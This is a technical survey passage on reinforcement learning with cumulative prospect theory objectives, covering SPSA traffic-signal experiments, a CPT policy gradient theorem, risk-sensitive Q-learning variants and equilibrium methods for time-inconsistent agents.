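A single SPSA estimate is crude. Suppose two parameters have true slopes of 3 and 1. When both signs are positive, the measured change is 3 + 1 = 4, and SPSA assigns a slope of 4 to both parameters. When the second sign is negative, the change is 3 − 1 = 2, and the estimated slopes are 2 and −2. The estimates average to 3 and 1, the true slopes. Because the signs are random, the influence of the other parameters on each estimate cancels out over many steps.

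Each step takes two batches of episodes. SPSA normally works with noisy measurements because the noise averages out, but the systematic error of the CPT estimate does not. Dividing by *c*, which has to shrink during training, amplifies that error. The batches therefore have to grow fast enough that the error shrinks faster than *c*. With the schedule for *c* that Jie and colleagues chose and an *h* of 0.61, step 500 needs roughly eight times as many samples as step 1. In the traffic test they kept the simulations at a fixed length, so the convergence proof does not strictly cover it.

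Under these conditions, Jie and colleagues prove that the parameters converge to a set of points where the CPT value has no upward slope, or to the boundary of the region that the designer allows. Such a point may be only a local optimum, and the proof gives no rate of convergence. Their second method samples whole parameter settings, gradually concentrates on the best ones, and converges to the global optimum in the limit.

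SPSA treats the simulator as a black box that takes parameters and produces returns. In a review published by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), an anonymous reviewer objected that nothing in the method depends on the agent making a sequence of decisions. The method therefore applies to almost any random quantity, but it does not use information about which actions led to which returns, as first-order methods do.

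### One junction and twelve routes

Jie and colleagues simulated a single junction where four roads meet at one set of traffic lights. Cars enter by any of the four roads and leave by one of the other three, which gives twelve routes. At each step, the agent chooses which compatible lights to turn green, based on the length of each queue and how long each lane has been red. It picks a combination at random, with higher-scoring combinations more likely, and training adjusts the weights in the score.

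The reference point for each route is its delay under fixed-time lights, which change on a set schedule. A driver who waits less than that has a gain equal to the time saved, and a driver who waits longer has a loss. The objective is the CPT value of these gains and losses on each route, averaged across routes and weighted by traffic. All parameters are the 1992 medians.

For comparison, Jie and colleagues also used SPSA to train a second policy to minimise average delay. They trained each policy for 500 steps, with two simulations per step that each recorded about 4,000 delays. These are the averages over ten test simulations.

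| Trained to | Average delay | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise average delay | 111.67 | 53.31 |
| Maximise CPT value | 116.21 | 59.91 |

The CPT policy made drivers wait 4% longer on average and raised the CPT value by 12%. Jie and colleagues' histogram of delays on one of the twelve routes extends to about 525 for the policy trained on average delay and only about 155 for the CPT policy.

The weighting of rare losses should produce this result. By the 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of waiting 400 longer than under the fixed-time lights lowers the average gain by 20 but the CPT value by about 49. The value curve flattens for large losses, which has the opposite effect, but here loss aversion and probability weighting outweigh it. Other objectives that penalise long waits might well shorten the tail too, but the 2018 test included none of them.

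The 2015 test included a third policy, which used the value function without probability weighting, and compared all three policies by their CPT values over 100 simulations. In slides from a talk by Prashanth and colleagues, the policy trained on average delay scored between roughly −336 and −156, the one without weighting scored between −188 and −76, and the CPT policy scored mostly above 20. The fixed-time lights scored −46.14.

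That result looks much stronger than the one from 2018, but two trained policies did worse than lights on a schedule, which is suspicious because a policy trained to shorten delays should at least not lengthen them. Training was shorter in 2015, with 200 steps and simulations a tenth as long, so the scores may reflect incomplete training as much as the choice of objective. In the longer test, the gap between the average-delay policy and the CPT policy was less than seven points.

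### Whether drivers would be more satisfied

No drivers took part in either test. Both tests used the CPT value as a measure of driver satisfaction, and the policy trained to raise that value scored highest. Another ICML reviewer called this "not surprising", because the other policies had been trained on other objectives. The tests are evidence that the optimiser works. Whether people would prefer the resulting traffic depends on how well the formula describes drivers.

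Some evidence supports the formula. Li and Hensher (2020), in *Understanding risky choice behaviour with travel time variability*, review studies in which people choose between journeys of uncertain duration, and find that these choices violate both linear utility and linear probability weighting. But *On the (Ir)relevance of Prospect Theory in Modelling Uncertainty in Travel Decisions* (2010) argues that transport researchers have often applied prospect theory too broadly, and that it lacks the concepts needed to explain repeated travel choices.

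That objection applies to a junction that commuters use every day. They learn its delays from experience, and people who learn odds that way often give rare events too little weight. If drivers do this, the lights protect them from rare long waits more than their own choices would justify. Drivers' reference point may also move. After a month with the new lights, a driver is likely to compare today's wait with last week's rather than with waits under the old schedule.

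Delay in seconds may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Wu, Levinson and Liu's online survey, *Perception of waiting time at signalized intersections*, found that perceived waiting time differs from actual waiting time and varies with signal design. A video survey, *Car drivers' perception and acceptance of waiting time at signalized intersections*, found that perceived waiting time also depends on how often a driver stops in the queue and whether the next junction is red too, neither of which the traffic objective includes.

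One of the ICML reviewers also asked whose preferences the parameters represent. The 1992 medians don't describe any particular driver, and traffic lights that serve thousands of people can't be tuned to each of them. The same reviewer questioned applying CPT to the total return, since people who experience outcomes one after another may not judge them by their sum. This objection matters less for traffic than it might elsewhere, because each trip through the junction has a single delay.

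The slides list as future work a crowdsourcing experiment to validate CPT. In a simple version, people would see the delays each policy produced at Jie and colleagues' junction and choose which lights they would rather have on their way to work.

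## Policy gradients for a prospect theory objective

Unlike SPSA, Lepel and Barakat's method (first posted in 2024, revised in 2026) uses information about which actions led to which returns. Both methods train a committed agent. The best policy for such an agent may have to choose actions at random, and it may also have to remember the rewards collected so far.

### When the best policy tosses a coin

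Prashanth and colleagues had already listed the search for a randomised policy as one of the difficulties that CPT brings to reinforcement learning. Lepel and Barakat give a small example with a single decision. Action A pays 1 for certain, and action B pays 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. The value function leaves amounts unchanged, and the weighting curve gives half of all the weight to the best 10% of outcomes:

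$$w(p)=\begin{cases}5p & \text{if } p\le 0.1\\ \tfrac12+\tfrac59\,(p-0.1) & \text{if } p>0.1\end{cases}$$

If the agent picks B with probability *q*, it gets at least 1 with probability 1 − *q*/2 and 1.5 with probability *q*/2. The CPT value is therefore *w*(1 − *q*/2) + 0.5 × *w*(*q*/2).

| Probability of choosing B | Chance of getting 1.5 | Mean return | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
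| 0.2 | 10% | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.08 |

Choosing B one time in five gives exactly a 10% chance of winning 1.5, which is where the steep part of the curve ends. Choosing B more often adds little weight to the prize but keeps raising the chance of ending with nothing.

Mixing A and B can be worth more than either one only because of the weighting curve. Without it, the value of a mixture always lies between the values of A and B. Lepel and Barakat designed their curve to favour mixing. With the 1992 curve and the same payoffs, the agent would take the certain 1, although that curve can also favour mixing, as it did for the gambler who tossed a coin before betting on a roulette number. Lepel and Barakat leave open whether there is any nonlinear curve for which a deterministic policy always suffices.

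Hu and colleagues found that letting the committed gambler in Barberis's five-bet casino randomize raised the CPT value only slightly. The best plan changed at only two points, where the gambler left with probabilities of 0.9% and 3.7% instead of always playing on.

### Why the agent has to remember its winnings

A curved value function creates a need for memory even without probability weighting. In one of Lepel and Barakat's test problems, the agent first receives +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever it does. It then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. (A third action always pays 0 and never helps.)

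With the 1992 value function and a reference point of zero, an agent that has won the first round should gamble. The certain 1 would bring its total to 2, which has a value of 1.84, while the gamble has an average value of 2.19. An agent that has lost the first round should take the certain 1, which brings its total back to zero, because the gamble has an average value of −0.20. An agent that follows this rule achieves an average value of 1.10. An agent that cannot remember the first round must treat both cases alike and can achieve at most 0.99.

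The earlier reward matters because it determines how far the agent is from the reference point. Only linear and exponential value functions avoid this dependence on past rewards. With a linear function, past rewards add the same amount to the value of every option, and with an exponential one they multiply every value by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

The agent doesn't need its whole history. Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder proved in 2014 that an agent maximising expected utility needs only the current state, the reward accumulated so far and the accumulated discount, as *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) recounts. Lepel and Barakat prove a similar result for CPT in episodes of fixed length. For any policy that uses the full history, they construct a randomised one that uses only the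 state, the time step and the total reward so far. When those three things are the same, it chooses each action as often as the original policy does, so it produces the same distribution of returns and the same CPT value. This also explains why the order of past wins and losses can help a casino gambler who has no coin, since the order substitutes for the coin and adds nothing for a gambler who can toss one.

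Probability weighting can make memory necessary even with an exponential value function. In another of their examples, the agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between a guaranteed 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Without memory, it does best by gambling 40% of the time, for a CPT value of 0.616. With memory, it gambles 40% of the time after receiving 1 and never after receiving 0, which raises the value to 0.625.

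### The policy gradient theorem

A trajectory is the full record of one episode, with its states, actions and rewards. A randomised policy with parameters θ gives each action *a* a probability π(*a* | *h*), where *h* is what the agent remembers. The gradient of the logarithm of that probability is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. According to the ordinary policy gradient theorem, the gradient of the expected return is

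$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,R\,\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

where *R* is the return of the trajectory. Each episode pushes θ towards the actions it contained, with a force proportional to its return. Lepel and Barakat's theorem replaces *R* with a transformed return φ(*R*):

$$\nabla C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\varphi(R)\,\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

$$\varphi(x)=\int_0^{v^+(x)}(w^+)'\big(P(v^+(R)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^{v^-(x)}(w^-)'\big(P(v^-(R)>z)\big)\,dz$$

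Here *v*⁺ is the value of a gain and *v*⁻ is the size of a loss's value, as in the traffic-light objective. The prime marks the slope of a weighting curve.

The proof for gains is as follows, and the same steps work for losses. If the possible gains have values 0 = *y*₀ < *y*₁ < … < *y*ₖ, the gain part of the CPT value is the sum of (*y*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ₋₁)*w*⁺(*P*ᵢ) over *i* = 1, …, *k*, where *P*ᵢ is the probability of reaching at least *y*ᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of each term with respect to θ is *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ₋₁ times the slope of *w*⁺ at *P*ᵢ times the gradient of *P*ᵢ. The gradient of *P*ᵢ is the average of the log-probability gradient over all trajectories, with those that don't reach *y*ᵢ counted as zero. For a given trajectory, φ is therefore the sum of *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ₋₁ times the slope of *w*⁺ at *P*ᵢ, taken over every *y*ᵢ with *i* ≥ 1 that the trajectory reaches. The environment's probabilities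 drop out of the log-probability gradient because they do not depend on θ, so the agent needs no model of the environment.

When probabilities are unweighted, the slope is 1 everywhere and φ(*x*) = *v*(*x*). If the value function also leaves amounts unchanged, φ(*x*) = *x* and the formula is the ordinary policy gradient theorem.

The choice between A and B illustrates the theorem. The table gives φ for each possible return when the agent picks B 10% of the time and when it picks B 30% of the time.

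| | B chosen 10% of the time | B chosen 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| φ(0) | 0 | 0 |
| φ(1) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| φ(1.5) | 3.06 | 0.83 |
| Average φ for action A | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Average φ for action B | 1.53 | 0.42 |

When the policy chooses B 10% of the time, the gradient makes B more likely, and at 30% it makes B less likely, so the policy settles at 20%. The ordinary gradient compares a return of 1 with an average of 0.75 and moves the policy towards A from every starting point.

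With the 1992 parameters, suppose a policy returns 10 in 90% of episodes, 50 in 5% and −50 in 5%.

| Return | Value *v* | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| −50 | −70.4 | −97.3 |

Since 95% of episodes produce a gain, the gradient multiplies the first 7.6 units of value by 2.05, the slope of the curve at 0.95. It multiplies the remaining 23.7 units of the best return by 1.35, the slope at 0.05, and the value of the rare loss by 1.38. All three slopes are above 1 because the human curve is steep near 0 and 1. At a probability of one half, the slope for gains is only about 0.51, so a gain with that probability has about half the influence on training that its value would suggest.

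*MDP-GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models to follow several instructions at once, borrows from prospect theory but does not follow this gradient. It passes each answer's advantage, roughly how much better the answer scored than the others in its group, through an S-shaped curve that is steeper for negative advantages, which makes the updates loss averse. But the resulting multiplier contains no decision weights, so the method does not maximise a CPT value of the return.

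### The algorithm

The agent has to estimate the probabilities inside φ from samples. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for *m* episodes, recording the actions and the return.
2. Run it for another *n* episodes, convert their returns to gains and losses in value, and sort them.
3. For each of the *m* episodes, estimate φ by climbing the sorted values from zero up to the episode's own value. Multiply the height of each step by the slope of the weighting curve at the share of sorted values that lie above it.
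4. Multiply each φ by the sum of that episode's log-probability gradients, and average over the *m* episodes.
5. Move θ a small distance in that direction.

The method adds only extra episodes and sorting to an ordinary policy gradient. Lepel and Barakat's code avoids the extra episodes by using one batch for both purposes.

With expected return, an algorithm can ignore rewards that arrived before an action when it assigns credit to that action, which removes a good deal of noise. This doesn't work for the prospect theory objective, because φ applies to the whole return and doesn't split into past and future parts. Every action in an episode therefore gets the same multiplier.

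### An infinite slope at both ends

The proofs assume that the designer knows the value function and the weighting curves, and that the slope of each curve is Lipschitz, meaning it changes at a limited rate. The 1992 curve violates the Lipschitz assumption because its slope becomes infinite at 0 and 1.

Lepel and Barakat's solution is to cut off the ends. They take the part of the curve between a small probability ε and 1 − ε and stretch it to cover the whole range from 0 to 1:

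$$w_\varepsilon(p)=\frac{w\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-w(\varepsilon)}{w(1-\varepsilon)-w(\varepsilon)}$$

This removes some of the overweighting of rare events that the curve is meant to describe. With ε set to 0.01, the weight of a 1% chance of a gain falls from 5.5% to 3.0%, and with ε set to 0.001 it falls to 4.6%. A smaller ε stays closer to the original curve but makes the ends steeper. The number of sorted episodes required for the guarantee grows with the square of the rate at which the slope changes, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies it by several hundred. Fewer episodes may be enough in practice, but a designer still has to choose ε, and psychological evidence offers little guidance at such low probabilities. Extending the proofs to the original curve is future work.

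### What the proofs guarantee

If the batches keep growing and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the algorithm converges to the set of stationary points, where the gradient of the CPT value is zero. This guarantee is no stronger than the one for SPSA.

The policy gradient has a looser sampling requirement than SPSA. It does not divide by a shrinking distance as SPSA does, so its batches can grow at any rate, as long as they grow without limit.

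The number of episodes *m* that guarantees a given gradient accuracy also grows only logarithmically with the number of policy parameters. At 95% confidence, with everything else fixed, going from a thousand parameters to a million raises *m* by about 60%. For SPSA, the number of samples needed for an accurate gradient grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The new method still needs many episodes for high precision. The total number of episodes guaranteed to bring the slope below a tolerance grows with the inverse fourth power of that tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as many.

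### The simulations

Lepel and Barakat tested how the policy gradient and SPSA scale on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. The agent starts in a corner and pays a small cost per move until it reaches a diagonal line of exits. The exits all have the same average reward but differ in risk, and the middle one is the safest. They tuned the step sizes of both methods and ran each ten times. SPSA's performance fell as the grid grew, while the policy gradient's held steady. This trend agrees with the theory, but the largest grid has only 81 cells, far fewer than the number of states modern policies handle.

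In another experiment, Lepel and Barakat returned to the choice between A and B and trained the policy 100 times at each of several batch sizes. The error in the final probability of choosing A shrank roughly with the square root of the batch size. With small batches, the agent chose A less often than the optimal 80% of the time. They attribute this to the steep part of the curve, which makes errors in estimating the top 10% of outcomes lopsided. In most of their other tests, batches of 5 to 32 episodes worked reasonably well.

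The closest test to Kahneman and Tversky's original questions used two choices. In one, the agent could take a certain 2 or an even chance of 5 or 0, and in the other, all the signs were reversed. An ordinary policy gradient gambled for the gain and accepted the certain loss, which are the choices with the higher average return. An agent with a risk-averse exponential utility took the certain outcome both times. The CPT agent took the certain gain and gambled on the loss, as most people do. The value function is enough to produce this pattern. With the exponent of 0.6 that Lepel and Barakat used, the certain 2 has a value of 1.52 and the gamble 1.31. For losses these values are negative, so the gamble is better.

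Lepel and Barakat's demonstration of probability weighting is less convincing. On a five-by-five grid, one cell gives a reward of 1,000,000 with a probability of 1% and −1,000 otherwise. The CPT agent headed for that cell more often than the agent with exponential utility, which they attribute partly to overweighting of the rare prize. But the cell's expected reward is 9,010, so a risk-neutral agent would also have reason to go there, and they did not include one in the comparison.

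Lepel and Barakat also simulated a house with solar panels and a battery, using public electricity prices and three different weighting curves. The results were as expected from the curves. The risk-averse agent kept its battery charged until late in the day, and its bad outcomes were the mildest. The risk-seeking agent sold heavily when prices were high around four in the afternoon, and its good outcomes were the best. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average. In a simulation of a car crossing a city with a congestion-prone centre, training sometimes got stuck in a poor local optimum, so they rewarded the agent for trying varied actions and, on the larger map, first trained it without risk preferences.

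Several simulations depart from the theory. Many use weighting curves made of straight segments, whose slope jumps at each corner, although the proofs require the slope to change gradually. The policies for trading and balancing a pendulum have no explicit memory, although in theory an agent with a curved value function may need to know its accumulated reward.

### What distortion risk measures cannot express

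Vijayan and Prashanth L.A.'s *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) had already derived a policy gradient for a related family of objectives common in finance and insurance. Each measure applies a single curve *g* to the probability of exceeding each level of return, and has no reference point or value function. A gain with probability *p* gets the weight *g*(*p*), and a loss with probability *p* gets 1 − *g*(1 − *p*). Lepel and Barakat's theorem includes these measures as a special case.

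No distortion risk measure can reproduce both of the CPT agent's choices above. Such a measure ranks the certain 2 above an even chance of 5 only if 5 × *g*(½) is less than 2, so *g*(½) must be below 0.4. It ranks an even chance of losing 5 above a certain loss of 2 only if *g*(½) is above 0.6. CPT avoids this conflict because it treats gains and losses separately.

The single curve of a distortion risk measure also ties the weight of a rare loss to the weight of a likely gain. The 1992 curves give a 99% chance of a gain a weight of 91.2% and a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 4.0%. With a single curve, weighting the gain at 91.2% would force a weight of 8.8% on the loss. CPT lets a designer make an agent very pessimistic about rare losses and decide separately how it treats gains.

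Lepel and Barakat go further and claim that no distortion risk measure can combine extreme pessimism about rare losses with mild optimism about rare gains. This is true if *g* is concave throughout or convex throughout. A *g* that is concave in one part and convex in another can combine them, because the weight of a rare gain depends on *g* near 0 and the weight of a rare loss depends on *g* near 1.

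Despite its extra freedom, CPT lacks coherence, a property that a distortion risk measure has when *g* is concave. Coherence means, among other things, that combining two risks is never worse than bearing them separately. Vijayan and Prashanth L.A. prefer to keep that property. A designer who wants a sensible rule for a bank's reserves has a good reason to choose the coherent measure, while one who wants to predict or match what people do has a reason to choose CPT.

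### Preferences the designer has to supply

The method takes the value function, the reference point and the weighting curves as given. Lepel and Barakat suggest fitting them to data, or representing them with neural networks and learning them together with the policy, but they have not tried either.

In their trading simulation, which used bitcoin prices from 2018 to 2022, lowering the reference point raised the CPT value of the agent's returns because more of the same results counted as gains. A system that adjusted its reference point to raise its own CPT value would therefore keep lowering it, without trading any better. The reference point and the curves have to be estimated from people's choices, separately from the training that maximises the CPT value.

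## Q-learning with prospect theory at every step

Prashanth and colleagues' traffic-light optimiser and Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient both score whole episodes, so neither can use the Bellman equation. Other methods keep the equation and apply the distortion inside it. At every step, they transform the next reward and the value of the next state, instead of computing the CPT value of the total return. An agent with this recursive objective can plan one step at a time, and its plan remains optimal at later steps. However, its preferences differ from those Tversky and Kahneman described.

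### Good and bad surprises

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of what each action is worth in each state. After an action, the agent compares that estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The difference is the prediction error:

$$e=r+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

The agent then adds η*e* to the estimate, where the learning rate η is a small fraction. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. If the estimate is 4, the error is +6 or −4, so the estimate rises on average. At 5 the errors cancel out, so the estimate settles at the mean reward.

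Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, multiply positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, with κ between −1 and 1. In effect, the agent learns at different rates from good and bad surprises. With κ = 0.5, the estimate in the example settles at 2.5, where half of +7.5 balances one and a half times −2.5. They transform the error rather than the return because there is no obvious way to learn from transformed returns without a model of the environment. They prove that their rule converges. But a positive κ lowers the value of every gamble, so the agent would buy insurance but never lottery tickets.

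Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the two multipliers with an increasing curve *u*. Each estimate then settles where the average transformed error is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[u\big(r+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)\Big]=0$$

For a gamble with two outcomes, applying a nonlinear curve to the errors has the same effect as weighting the probabilities. The table shows the results for the gambles from the 1992 experiment under two of the curves that Shen and colleagues plotted. One curve squares the size of each error and then halves the result for positive errors. The other takes the square root of the size and multiplies the result by 1.5 for negative errors.

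| Gamble | Students' median answer | Squared errors | Square-root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win 100 | +14 | +14 | +0.1 |
| 95% chance to win 100 | +78 | +76 | +99.4 |
| 5% chance to lose 100 | −8 | −24 | −0.6 |
| 95% chance to lose 100 | −84 | −86 | −99.9 |

The squared errors reproduce all four human attitudes and come close to three of the four numbers. But the squared-error curve gets steeper away from zero, while the prospect theory value function gets flatter. The square-root curve does flatten, but it makes the agent almost ignore rare events. Shen and colleagues match the square-root curve to prospect theory's weighting of losses. This looks like a mistake, since the 1992 curve for losses also overweights rare ones.

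The agent fits the 5% chance of a loss poorly because of its design. It judges each payment against its own current estimate, so a payment of 10 dollars counts as a loss if it expected 15. As a result, adding a sure 100 dollars to every outcome raises the agent's value by exactly 100. Its values for a 95% chance of winning 100 dollars and a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars must therefore differ by 100, but the students' answers differ by 86. The agent also can't be cautious about an even chance of winning 100 dollars and bold about an even chance of losing 100 dollars, as people often are.

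Shen and colleagues nevertheless found that their rule fitted people's choices in a sequential investment task significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. In brain scans taken during the task, activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the transformed error.

Learning with a power curve also causes a numerical problem when the exponent is below 1, because the curve is infinitely steep at zero and the errors approach zero as learning succeeds. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, shift each half of the curve by a small constant ε to keep the slope finite. With an exponent of 0.88 and ε = 0.01, the slope at zero is about 1.5. They wanted a rule that reliably converges because they use it to infer people's risk attitudes from their behaviour.

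### When the starting estimate decides the result

Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, avoid transforming the error. Ordinary Q-learning moves an estimate part of the way towards a target, and that description no longer holds once a curve bends the error. They transform the value of the next state and leave the current reward alone, so the target becomes

$$r+\beta\,u\big(\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)$$

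The curve *u* is S-shaped and steepest at the reference point. It raises values above that point and lowers values below it.

Take a single state that pays 2 at every step, with β = 0.8. Ordinary Q-learning settles at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Let *u* be a logistic curve, the kind Borkar and Chandak used in their simulations, running from 0 to 10 with its midpoint at 6:

$$u(x)=\frac{10}{1+\exp(-2(x-6))}$$

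An agent that starts with an estimate of 6.5 passes it through the curve, gets 7.3, and computes a target of 2 + 0.8 × 7.3 = 7.8. From 7.8 the next target is 9.8, and the estimate settles just below 10. An agent that starts at 5.5 gets targets of 4.2 and then 2.2, and its estimate settles just above 2. Both agents have the same environment and update rule, but the first agent's final estimate is nearly five times the second's.

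In ordinary Q-learning, each round of updates multiplies the gap between two sets of estimates by β or less, so every starting point leads to the same answer. Here the curve first multiplies the gap by its slope, so the gap can grow wherever the slope exceeds 1/β. In this example 1/β is 1.25, and the curve's slope at its midpoint is 5.

Borkar and Chandak add a little random noise to the agent's estimates to make the mathematics smoother, and assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Raising one estimate can then only raise the targets of the others. They use this to prove that the averaged learning process comes to rest and does not cycle, from all but exceptional starting points. There is a highest and a lowest resting point, with any others in between. The regions above and below the steep part of the curve each contain at most one resting point, and any such point is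 stable. If the slope is less than 1/β everywhere, there is only one resting point.

In simulations with 2 to 100 states, a steep curve usually led to either the highest or the lowest resting point, depending on where the estimates started. Borkar and Chandak had to construct a four-state system by hand to show that more than two stable resting points are possible. It had four, and the middle two attracted only estimates that started very close to them. Applying the curve to the current reward as well as the future value raised the high resting point and lowered the low one.

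So a designer who uses a steep curve has to choose the starting estimates as carefully as the curve. The design also omits much of prospect theory. It has no probability weighting, and it has no loss aversion because a logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, a 2026 study of repeated games, avoids the problem of several resting points in another way. Its agents learn ordinary Q-values and apply CPT only when they choose an action. Because Q-values are averages, CPT cannot distort the risks that the agent averaged over while learning.

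### The full CPT value at every step

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) adds probability weighting. Its agent minimises costs, and the value of an action is the CPT value of the immediate cost plus the discounted value of the next state. To estimate this value, the agent repeats the action from the same state many times, sorts the results and gives them decision weights, much as Jie and colleagues did with whole returns. Outside a simulator, an agent can seldom repeat an action from the same state. Of the paper's two algorithms, CPT-SARSA updates the action values under the current policy, and CPT-Actor-Critic also adjusts the policy separately.

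They prove that the estimates converge to a single answer for each policy. The proof assumes weighting curves with a bounded slope, which the 1992 curves in their experiments do not have. Their defining equation averages over the possible next states before applying CPT, but the algorithm applies the decision weights across sampled next states. The two methods give different values when the risk comes from which state the agent reaches next, as it does in their tests.

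In the larger test, the agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to another neighbouring cell. The penalty is 1 for an ordinary cell and 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the four obstacles. After training, Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times and averaged the number of visits to each obstacle.

| Cost of the obstacle | Ordinary Q-learning | CPT-Actor-Critic | CPT-SARSA |
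|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CPT agents avoided the obstacles, and in most runs they also incurred a lower total cost than the Q-learning agent. The lower cost casts doubt on the avoidance result, because Q-learning is designed to minimise discounted cost. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, an agent that wandered over ordinary cells forever would incur a discounted cost of only 10, the same as one visit to the lowest-cost obstacle. A Q-learning agent that hits this obstacle 30 times per run has probably not finished learning. The first traffic-light test had the same weakness.

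The test also uses little of prospect theory. All costs are positive, so no result crosses the reference point of zero and loss aversion plays no part. Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents behave more like a human user, but they did not compare the agents with people.

### How the length of a step changes the agent's preferences

Suppose an agent wins a prize only if two independent 10% chances both succeed, so the true probability of winning is 1%. An agent that weights the total result once gives the prize a weight of about 5.5%. A recursive agent weights each stage separately. It gives each 10% chance a weight of 18.6%, so the prize gets a weight of 0.186 × 0.186, or about 3.5%. If both agents value money linearly, a $100 prize is worth $5.53 to the first and $3.47 to the second.

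Nothing limits the number of stages to two. The table divides the same 1% chance into equal independent stages.

| Number of stages | Chance at each stage | Weight of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.08% |

With ten stages, the agent weights the prize at less than a tenth of its true probability. Its weighting curve overweights rare events, but success at each stage is likely, and the curve underweights likely events. Under the rule of Shen and colleagues, the prize's weight also depends on the number of stages. Their squared-error curve gives the 1% prize a weight of 6.6% in one stage and 3.6% in two.

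In many systems, the designer chooses the length of a step. Making a robot's controller decide twice as often can change the recursive agent's risk preferences, even if the robot, its task and its parameters stay the same.

If the recursion also passes the next state's value through the value function, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues' does, amounts shrink as well. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, a sure 100 dollars that arrives after ten steps is raised to that power ten times and comes out at 3.6, even without discounting. Shen and colleagues' rule avoids this because it leaves the value of a sure amount unchanged.

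The recursive agent never has to abandon a plan, so it would not behave like Barberis's gambler. But the evidence for CPT comes mostly from people judging whole gambles, so a designer who wants to match those judgements cannot simply copy the 1992 parameters into a recursive objective.

### A game between present and future selves

A sophisticated agent evaluates the total result with CPT and accepts that its preferences will change. It treats each later decision as the move of another player, a future self that judges the odds from its own position. A policy is an equilibrium if no self, at any time or in any state, can do better by changing its own action while the later selves follow the policy.

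Suppose an agent in the lottery has a 10% chance of reaching the second stage, where it can choose between a sure 25 dollars and a 10% chance of 100. At the start, planning to gamble is worth 5.53 dollars and planning to take the 25 is worth 0.186 × 25 = 4.66, so the committed agent gambles. At the second stage, the gamble is worth only 18.60, so an agent free to choose takes the 25. The sophisticated agent accounts for this from the start and values the game at 4.66. The recursive agent assigns the game the same value.

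If the sure amount is 15 dollars, every agent gambles at the second stage, but these two agents value the game differently. The sophisticated agent values it at 5.53 because it weights the prize's overall 1% chance once. The recursive agent values it at 3.47, so only the recursive agent would accept 4.50 dollars not to play.

To find an equilibrium, the agent works backwards from the last decision. At each earlier decision, it needs the whole distribution of final results that its later choices will produce. Hu and Zhou do this for CPT, with probability weighting, in a five-bet casino. When the weighting is mild (δ = 0.9, with α = 0.5), a naive agent that observes its own behaviour becomes sophisticated after one repetition, and an agent that cannot randomise its choices by tossing coins is sophisticated from the start. Their method needs known odds and few enough states to list.

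Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, learn an equilibrium from experience. When preferences change over time, improving the policy at one state can make another state worse. Their algorithm, backward policy iteration, therefore starts at the last time step and works back to the first, so that the agent at each step responds to its later selves after they have updated. They prove that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium and stops after finitely many rounds, and they demonstrate it on the problem of choosing investments with a high average return and a low variance.

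Lesmana and Pun's objective allows rewards to depend on the time and state at which the agent evaluates them, and allows a curved function of the average final state. A reference point that moves with the agent's current wealth fits this form. Probability weighting does not fit, although they mention it among their motivations, because it depends on the whole distribution and not just its average.

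The same limit applies to Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), who work in continuous time in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*. Their algorithm keeps auxiliary functions that record what the future selves' behaviour will lead to. With these fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a modified reward, and a policy gradient improves the policy. The algorithm then updates the auxiliary functions to match the new policy, and repeats. Guo and colleagues prove that this updating step converges. They tested the algorithm on two investment problems with known solutions, one that penalises variance and one with a discount rate that changes over time. It came close to the correct equilibrium in both, though results in the second problem varied more between runs than they did with ordinary discounting.

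A designer could in principle extend these methods to probability weighting by simulating the later policy from each state and sorting the returns, but this would take very many simulations.

Lesmana and Pun give two reasons for preferring an equilibrium to a committed plan. The first is that over a long horizon, events may differ greatly from what the agent expected at the start, and an agent that acts for a person should be able to reconsider. The second is that no general method finds committed plans. This reason is weaker for CPT, since SPSA and the policy gradient both train committed agents.

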